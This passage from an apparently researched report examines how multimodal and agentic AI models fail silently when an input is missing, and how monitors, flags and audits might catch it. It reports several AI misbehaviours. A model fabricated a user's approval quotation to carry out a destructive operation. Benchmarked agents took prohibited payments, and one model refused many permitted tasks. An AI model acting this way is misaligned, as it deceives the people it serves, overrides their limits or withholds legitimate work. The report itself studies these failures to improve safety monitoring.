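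That is still a lot, and much of it must come from patterns in the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, accuracy fell in 23 subjects and rose in five. They think that a model that behaves as if it had an image picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark, whereas a model told to guess reasons more cautiously from the question alone. They acknowledge that they haven't observed this directly. The instruction announced the missing image, asked for a guess and asked for a reason, and any of these could have changed the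 answers. They also tested only one model. A useful control would be to announce that the image is missing but ask the model to answer as if it were there.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two sets of medical multiple-choice questions, named after the journals NEJM and JAMA. Clinicians also picked out 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. This is the accuracy of three of the six models they tested:

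| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | The 175 questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% | 3.4% |

GPT-5's score on the 175 questions fell to chance (20%) when Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with unrelated ones, so the model had evidently relied on familiar combinations of questions and options. Replacing a single wrong option with "Unknown" raised its score by about five points, roughly the gain expected if the model never chose "Unknown" and so had one fewer option to consider.

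GPT-4o has by far the lowest score because it often refused to answer. Refusals count as wrong answers in an accuracy table, but for a monitor, a refusal is the best possible response to a missing image. GPT-4o didn't refuse every time an image was missing, since it lost only one point on JAMA, where the text usually contains enough information to answer.

GPT-5 answered 116 of the 175 questions correctly with the image and 66 without it. Removing the image turned at least 50 right answers into wrong ones or refusals. Gu and colleagues don't report how many of these responses mentioned the missing image, so the rate of silent failures is unknown. Their prompts told the models to reply only with an option, which left little room for a warning.

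### A test in which almost nothing survived

A test on search agents seems to contradict these results. In *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, Wu, Gao and Yang (2026) gave four models a question, an image and web search tools. They then repeated the 208 runs that had ended in a correct answer, replacing the image with a blank white one. Only two answers were still correct, and in both cases the question itself contained enough information.

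The tasks explain much of the difference. A medical question often comes with a case history and a short list of options, so a model can rule out some options or recognise a familiar pattern. The search questions have no such list, and an agent can't choose useful search terms if it can't tell what the image shows.

The measures also differ, since Wu and colleagues counted correct answers rather than mirages. They don't say how many of the 206 lost runs were loud failures, where the agent pointed out the blank image, and how many were silent ones, where it gave a confident wrong answer. The test therefore shows that the questions require the image, but it isn't evidence that search agents notice when one is missing.

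(Wu and colleagues also use "silent failure" more broadly, to include correct answers that rest on faulty evidence.)

### Models from the second half of 2026

There seem to be no published Phantom-0 results for models released since July 2026, so the best evidence comes from the developers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test Anthropic ran for this problem, using 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders.

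Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) states that Mythos 5.1 is less likely to "hallucinate inputs" than previous models. This finding comes from about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one model probed Mythos 5.1 and another scored its behaviour. Anthropic considers such scores useful mainly for comparing models, so they suggest a decline but don't measure how often Mythos 5.1 makes up the contents of a missing image.

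Models still invent inputs, though. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Fable 5.1, it found a case in which the model needed a user's explicit approval for a destructive operation and supplied a quotation the user had never written. Cases in which the model got around restrictions, including this one, made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses.

OpenAI's reports provide less evidence. The vision tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover harmful requests that include an image, not requests with a missing one. Newer models also aren't always better at noticing gaps. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) found that, in health conversations, GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when information might be missing. Mirages have probably become rarer in Anthropic's models, but it's unclear by how much, or whether the same is true of other companies' models.

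### What could flag a missing image

The simplest monitor is software outside the model. As with any modality, it can flag every case with a missing or blank image if it checks what reaches the model and not just the upload. It doesn't catch an X-ray from another patient, which was the kind of error that most often remained after the training by Ahmed and colleagues.

Chowdhury and Miah also try to detect mismatches in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026). According to Ahmed and colleagues, the method uses CLIP, a separate network that relates images to text, to track how well the image fits the question, and combines this with a check for blank images and the model's own assessment. This could catch a photograph of a dog sent in place of an X-ray, but two patients' X-rays may fit the same question equally well.

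Asadi and colleagues propose running the model with and without the image and comparing the answers. If the answers match, the image may have made no difference. They report that a system of cardiac models that used these comparisons, along with checks between modalities, had no mirages and was as accurate as before.

For short answers, however, this comparison would raise many false alarms. GPT-5 answered 80.9% of the NEJM questions correctly with the image and 67.6% without it, so it must have given the same correct answer both times on at least 48% of them. For JAMA, the figure is at least 69%. A monitor that flagged every unchanged answer would flag all of these, even though the image was there. Comparing longer descriptions, or the spread of answers over several runs, should work better.

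A mirage may also leave traces inside the model. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compared different wordings of the same question about the same image, some of which led to mirages. A linear classifier could distinguish those wordings from the rest using the internal activations of two open models. A classifier given only the words of the question could not, so the signal isn't just a matter of phrasing.

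The same study distinguishes two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from language patterns and hardly uses its visual processing. In the second, it forms false visual content internally and answers from that. A monitor trained on one kind may miss the other, and it needs access to the model's activations.

#### Stated confidence and repeated answers

A model's stated confidence may not indicate whether its answer is right. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the on-device language model that Apple makes available to app developers, which has roughly 3 billion parameters. They tested it only on text. Its stated confidence averaged almost 99%, whether or not it was right.

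They also asked each question five times and measured how well the answers agreed. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

| Signal | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement across five answers | 0.75 | 0.79 |

In another test, a filter withheld an answer whenever the five samples disagreed too much. Without the filter, the model was right on 44 of 103 factual questions and confidently wrong on the other 59. With it, the model gave 24 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The filter removed most of the errors but also almost half of the right answers, and it requires five times as much computing.

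In the audit, the closest analogue to a missing image is a question with a false premise, such as one about something that doesn't exist. The model confidently made up answers to 57 of 76 such questions without the filter and to two with it. This suggests repeated sampling could catch many mirages too. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from non-existent scans varied from run to run, and a monitor could have flagged that disagreement.

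However, a model's runs can agree even without the image. If a question suggests one obvious answer, such as clear lungs, all five runs may give it and pass the filter. Similarly, the best ECG-only predictor gives most patients an estimate near the average.

The results for stated confidence come from a small model. Larger models may do better, but they can have the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

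### Agents that act with evidence missing

An agent that is missing an input can act without first producing a report for anyone to read. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EpiSEM-Bench* with 300 pairs of tasks and no images. In one pair, a user asks the agent to pay $42,800. The approver may authorise up to $30,000 in one version and up to $50,000 in the other, so the agent should pay only in the second.

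The researchers then removed facts such as this limit from everything the agent's tools returned. All the remaining information was true. In a further test, the agent could also use an audit tool that supplied the missing facts on request. These are the results for four of the ten models:

| Model | Permitted tasks completed, all facts shown | Prohibited action, all facts shown | Prohibited action, facts removed | Prohibited action, facts removed but audit tool available |
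|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 51.0% | 3.0% | 21.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 57.0% | 5.3% | 33.3% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3% | 4.0% | 45.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.0% | 77.3% | 97.3% | 94.0% |

The increase from the second column to the third overstates the effect of removing facts. With all the facts, each agent had one chance per task to do something prohibited. With facts removed, the researchers tried several omissions per task and counted the task as a failure if any of them led to a prohibited action. GPT-6-Luna failed on 21% of the tasks by this count, but on average in only 7.9% of the omissions, which is still more than twice its rate with all the facts. The two newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic here are the companies' small, fast versions, and the larger ones may behave differently.

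Qwen3-14B completed the most permitted tasks, largely because it did what the user asked whether or not the task was permitted. GPT-6-Luna was the safest, but it completed only half of the permitted tasks even when it had all the facts. When the audit tool was available, GPT-6-Luna obtained the missing facts and then acted correctly in both versions of a task only 30.5% of the time, compared with 58.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A model can therefore have a low rate of prohibited actions because it checks the facts or because it often refuses.

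A missing fact is harder to detect from outside than a missing image. Software can count attachments, but a payment record without the approver's limit may look complete. To catch the gap, developers would have to list the facts each kind of action requires, check for them as a presence mask does for modalities, and block the action until all are present.

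## What the distinction changes in safety monitoring

Bui and colleagues call a high silent rate "the dangerous regime". The argument for this has three premises, each only partly true: a flag leads someone to review the case, the reviewer corrects the mistake, and people act on unflagged mistakes.

Suppose staff review a flagged case with probability r, a reviewer corrects a wrong decision with probability c, and someone catches an unflagged mistake anyway with probability u. Then

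$$P(\text{loud failure stands}) = 1 - rc, \qquad P(\text{silent failure stands}) = 1 - u$$

A silent failure is more dangerous than an equally serious loud one only if rc is larger than u. If nobody looks at the flags, r is zero, so a loud failure does at least as much harm as a silent one.

### Whether flags lead to a review

Hospitals have tested ECG screening for low ejection fraction in randomised trials, which give some idea of r. The largest, EAGLE, covered 22,641 patients with no diagnosis of heart failure. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* explains that a positive result triggered an email suggesting an echocardiogram, with follow-up emails if the doctor neither ordered one nor gave a reason.

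The software flagged only 6% of patients. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 49.6% of flagged patients had an echocardiogram when their doctors got the alert, compared with 38.1% in the control group, where doctors didn't see the result. The alert raised the rate by 11.5 percentage points, but about half of the flagged patients whose doctors got it still didn't have the test.

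These alerts recommended a test and didn't warn that the model might be wrong, so doctors might respond differently to a low-margin flag. They did help, though. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, a meta-analysis of three trials with 37,467 participants, found 36% more new diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 50% or less (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%). In the Taiwanese trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, diagnoses rose from 1.1% to 1.5% of patients while the use of echoes hardly changed, so the alerts probably steered echoes towards the patients who needed them.

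A wider flag can lead staff to review fewer errors if the extra flags tire them. In the invented population, raising κ from 5 to 10 increases the share of patients flagged from 5% to 20% and the share of errors flagged from 18% to 51%. If staff review every flag at κ = 5 but only a random third at κ = 10, they do a third more reviews but reach only 17% of the errors, down from 18%.

### Whether reviewers correct what they see

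Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

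| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Falsely marked brain scans rated normal, without AI | Same scans rated normal, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but the most experienced readers fully resisted the false suggestions only on the brain scans, a result based on 30 readings per group. The mammography suggestions were also wrong far more often than a usable product's would be, so neither set of figures gives a value of c for everyday practice.

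Physicians who consult a chatbot have a similar problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial of automation bias with GPT-4o. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases. One group could consult error-free suggestions, while the other group's suggestions contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

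*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested something close to a monitor. In it, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. The control group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw its benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is decent evidence that warnings can help, although the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

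A general warning may be less effective. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. It also notes that nobody has tested sonographers with deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning, so the size of the effect in echocardiography is unknown.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from AI as when it came from a human. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them. But that count excludes the AI errors that most radiologists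 accepted, so it can't show how often they caught its errors.

Readers can perform better on average with AI assistance and still be poor at correcting the AI's errors. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers' AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.900 with AI assistance, but they followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed a finding.

When the echo is missing, rereading the ECG can't recover what it would have shown. Even a reviewer with no automation bias may be unable to tell from the ECG that a patient's ejection fraction is 30%. A flag caused by a missing modality should lead to the missing test where possible, because a second opinion on the remaining input is a much weaker check.

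### What happens to mistakes without a flag

Doctors discover some silent failures anyway. In EAGLE, 1,879 of the patients whom the software had cleared (17.3%) got an echo for other reasons, and 24 of them had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Doctors in the alert group diagnosed 102 such patients, so nearly a quarter of those diagnosed had no alert.

If an echo always corrects the error, rc is about 0.50 and u about 0.17. Half of the loud failures would then go uncorrected, compared with 83% of the silent ones. This probably exaggerates the value of a flag, since the flagged patients had more echoes even when their doctors saw no alert. The randomised comparison gives a difference of only 11.5 points. Silent failures seem more dangerous on these figures, but a flag helps little unless the hospital makes sure someone acts on it.

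The echo also reveals a needless referral, even if no monitor flagged the error. Missed referrals have no such check, so they account for most of the danger from silent failures.

### Diagnostic coverage

Engineers have long counted dangerous, undetected failures separately. Functional safety engineering deals with equipment that must act in an emergency, such as a valve that shuts off gas. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains how the international standard IEC 61508 classifies failures in such equipment. It counts a valve that can't close as a dangerous failure and one that closes unnecessarily as a safe failure. Diagnostics detect some dangerous faults immediately, but others stay hidden because the valve is normally open and rarely needs to close. If the valve is tested once a year, a hidden fault lasts about six months on average.

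Write λ_DD for the rate of dangerous detected failures and λ_DU for the rate of dangerous undetected ones. The diagnostic coverage is

$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_D} = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}}$$

If a device has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours and its diagnostics detect 90 of them, the coverage is 90%. For a model, the nearest equivalent is the share of missed referrals that the monitor flags. In the six-patient example without the echo, the model misses patients A, B, D and F, and a monitor with κ = 5 flags only B of these four, so the coverage is 25%. One minus the silent rate is 50%. The two figures differ because coverage includes patient D, whom the model misses even with both inputs, and excludes patient E, whom it refers needlessly.

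IEC 61508 also requires a safe failure fraction, which adds the rate of safe failures, λ_S, to both parts of the ratio:

$$SFF = \frac{\lambda_{DD} + \lambda_S}{\lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU} + \lambda_S}$$

This would be a poor target for a medical model because developers could improve the measure by adding needless referrals, without finding any more patients with heart failure.

Counting dangerous undetected failures separately also works for a learned model, as does the rule that "dangerous" depends on the use, but the failure rates transfer poorly. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* entry reproduces the standard's definition, which covers hardware failures. Hardware wears out at random times, so engineers can estimate failures per hour. A fixed model makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input. This is what Lundteigen calls a systematic failure, which only a change to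 the design or procedures removes. How often the mistake occurs depends on which patients arrive and which inputs they lack, so coverage measured in one hospital may not hold in another.

A margin monitor's warning is also less useful than a hardware diagnostic, which finds a fault that someone can repair or triggers a shutdown. The monitor only shows that an estimate is near 40%, and a clinic has no equivalent of a shutdown, since referring everyone and referring nobody both have drawbacks.

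The missing input itself is much more like a hardware fault, which engineers have a way to detect. Industrial pressure sensors typically send a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. Even the lowest pressure gives a current above zero, so a reading of zero can only mean a fault, such as a broken wire. A placeholder value that never occurs in real data would mark a missing echo in the same way, provided the model was trained with it.

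Automated driving researchers already score monitors partly by the errors they miss. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a "safety gain" that includes a penalty for each error the monitor fails to detect, alongside a measure of whether the car can still do its job. Most monitors don't provide enough information for such a calculation. According to *CUBICS* (2026), they typically report whether the system has violated a constraint, but not a probability of failure.

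Safety standards for AI are developing slowly. ISO/IEC (2024) published a technical report on functional safety and AI with an annex on IEC 61508. A related ISO/IEC specification with application examples was still a committee draft in April 2026.

### Choosing a response for each modality

A hospital that knows the silent rate for each modality, and the number of induced failures used to estimate it, can set a different rule for each missing input. If losing the echo causes many silent failures and losing the ECG causes few, the software could refuse to decide without the echo but continue without the ECG.

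The hospital can also order the missing test. Thao and colleagues estimate that an echo costs $1,801 and an ECG $50. At that price, echoes for flagged patients in EAGLE cost about $7,900 for each low ejection fraction found, while echoes for cleared patients cost about $141,000. Ordering an echo for everyone is therefore hard to justify in a population like EAGLE's, and it would leave the model with no purpose.

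Flagging more cases requires more reviews, as the earlier calculations showed, and still misses some errors. The hospital can't learn from any of these measures how many errors remain among the unflagged decisions. To estimate that number, it has to take a random sample of unflagged cases and find out the true answers.

### Auditing unflagged cases

Suppose a fraction p of unflagged decisions is wrong. The chance that a random sample of n contains no error is

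$$(1-p)^n$$

If the true error rate among unflagged cases were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A hospital that audits 300 unflagged cases and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of cases audited, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 audited cases with no errors.

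A limit of 1% still allows 100 wrong decisions among 10,000 unflagged patients. If the audit finds three errors in 300, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. At the price above, the 300 echoes would cost about $540,000, so a hospital might spread them over a year or share the audit with other hospitals that use the same model.

The hospital should sample each presence mask separately. If one unflagged patient in ten lacks an echo, a general sample of 300 includes only about 30 such patients, and finding no errors among them puts the upper confidence limit on their error rate at nearly 10%. Whoever measures the ejection fraction shouldn't see the model's estimate first, given the results of the experiments on automation bias.

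The audit measures the share of unflagged decisions that are wrong, rather than the silent rate. A doctor reading an unflagged result needs to know that share.

EAGLE shows why the sample must be random. Among cleared patients who had an echo, 1.3% had a low ejection fraction. If the rate were the same among the 9,002 cleared patients without an echo, about 115 of them would have gone undiagnosed, compared with the 102 whom doctors found. But doctors chose whom to send for an echo, presumably those who seemed more ill, so the real number is probably lower. Thao and colleagues had to rely on an error rate from earlier validation studies. A few hundred randomly assigned echoes would have given them a direct estimate.

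Monitoring the whole stream can't replace an audit, because it detects only changes and would miss any mistakes the model has been making since launch.

### Clinics without the expensive test

Silent failures are much more common at sites that often lack an input. Suppose one hospital lacks an echo for one patient in fifty, while a rural clinic has no scanner at all. In the invented population, the best ECG-only predictor with κ = 5 fails silently for 8.6% of patients. At that rate, silent failures would affect about 2 patients per 1,000 at the hospital and 86 per 1,000 at the clinic. A real clinic's patients would be healthier, which should lower its figure, but the clinic would still use the reduced model for every patient.

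*Toward Resilient Medical Multimodal AI*, by Hou, Moraros and colleagues, describes missing modalities as the norm in rural hospitals and community clinics. Jana Lipkova, a researcher on AI in cancer care, says in VJOncology's *Challenges in integrating multimodal cancer AI models in clinical practice* that a model that predicts better but needs expensive tests may widen the gap between patients.

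Having the model refuse to decide when the test is missing doesn't solve this. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* notes that a model that can't function without full data effectively excludes patients in poorer settings, whose records are more often incomplete. A clinic in such a setting has to choose between a model with more silent failures and no model. It is also the least able to audit the model, because every audited patient must travel for an echocardiogram. Patients who can't travel drop out of the audit sample, so the sample is no longer random.

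Even if such a clinic switches to a model built for the ECG alone, it still needs a way to get an echo for the patients the model flags. Bui and colleagues add that echos are also harder for developers to use, because the video files are large and matching them to ECGs takes custom work. They see this as a reason to expect that systems will run without echos.

### Why incident records contain few silent failures

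In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) studied software that passes requests to several AI providers. They sorted five well-documented failures by where they arose and by whether standard monitoring detected them. Three were loud, meaning monitoring detected them, and two were silent. Loud failures set off alarms, so engineers report and fix them. Silent failures rarely enter the records, which Pandey and Singh call survivorship bias.

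In one of the silent cases, the software mixed up conversations. It worked almost perfectly with five simultaneous sessions, but a measure of whether conversations kept their context fell to about 28% with 100 sessions. Every request still returned a success code, and Pandey and Singh noticed the problem only because they were testing the content of the answers. In the other case, a proxy merged the arguments of separate tool calls, and a developer found the fault by reading the raw data while looking for a different problem.

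Five cases can't show how common silent failures are, and they don't establish Pandey and Singh's claim that the most severe failures are silent. One of the loud failures brought down the entire system, and the mixed-up conversations occurred in their own test software. The argument that records undercount silent failures is still sound. If a hospital has 50 loud and 50 silent failures and discovers 80% of the loud ones but 10% of the silent ones, its records will contain 40 loud failures and 5 silent ones. A reader would conclude that about one failure in nine is silent, when half are.

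Medical errors are probably even harder to trace. A patient the model wrongly clears may develop symptoms a year later, and the medical record will then list heart failure without mentioning a software fault.

Some of the clinical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Hou and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence for multimodal data integration in oncology* (2022) as showing that survival models confidently put patients in the wrong risk group when a modality is missing. That paper is a review of methods, and its abstract mentions no such experiment. The claim is plausible, but this citation isn't enough to treat it as a measured result.

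### What funders and standards bodies ask for

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds multimodal clinical tools through a programme called PRIMED-AI. NIH Common Fund's *PRIMED-AI Error Mitigation and Technical Management Plan*, last reviewed in July 2026, describes a plan of up to three pages that applicants for three of its grants must submit. When describing their data collection, applicants should consider missing modalities and how including or leaving out a modality could affect the model. They must explain how they will detect drifts in accuracy after initial deployment, and are expected to test the tool on the kind of patients it is meant for.

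The plan doesn't require a silent rate or results with each input removed. Its accuracy requirement may still lead to audits, because measuring accuracy in use takes true answers, and collecting them only for flagged patients would miss the silent failures.

In June, ISO (2026) published guidance on managing the risks of medical devices that use machine learning. The guidance excludes large language models and generative AI, so it wouldn't cover a vision-language model that describes an X-ray it never received.

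Reporting guidelines have a similar gap. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* reviews three of them, MINIMAR, TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, and finds that none specifies how a multimodal cancer tool should handle missing modalities. The paper proposes an extension that would require developers to report performance with one or more modalities missing.
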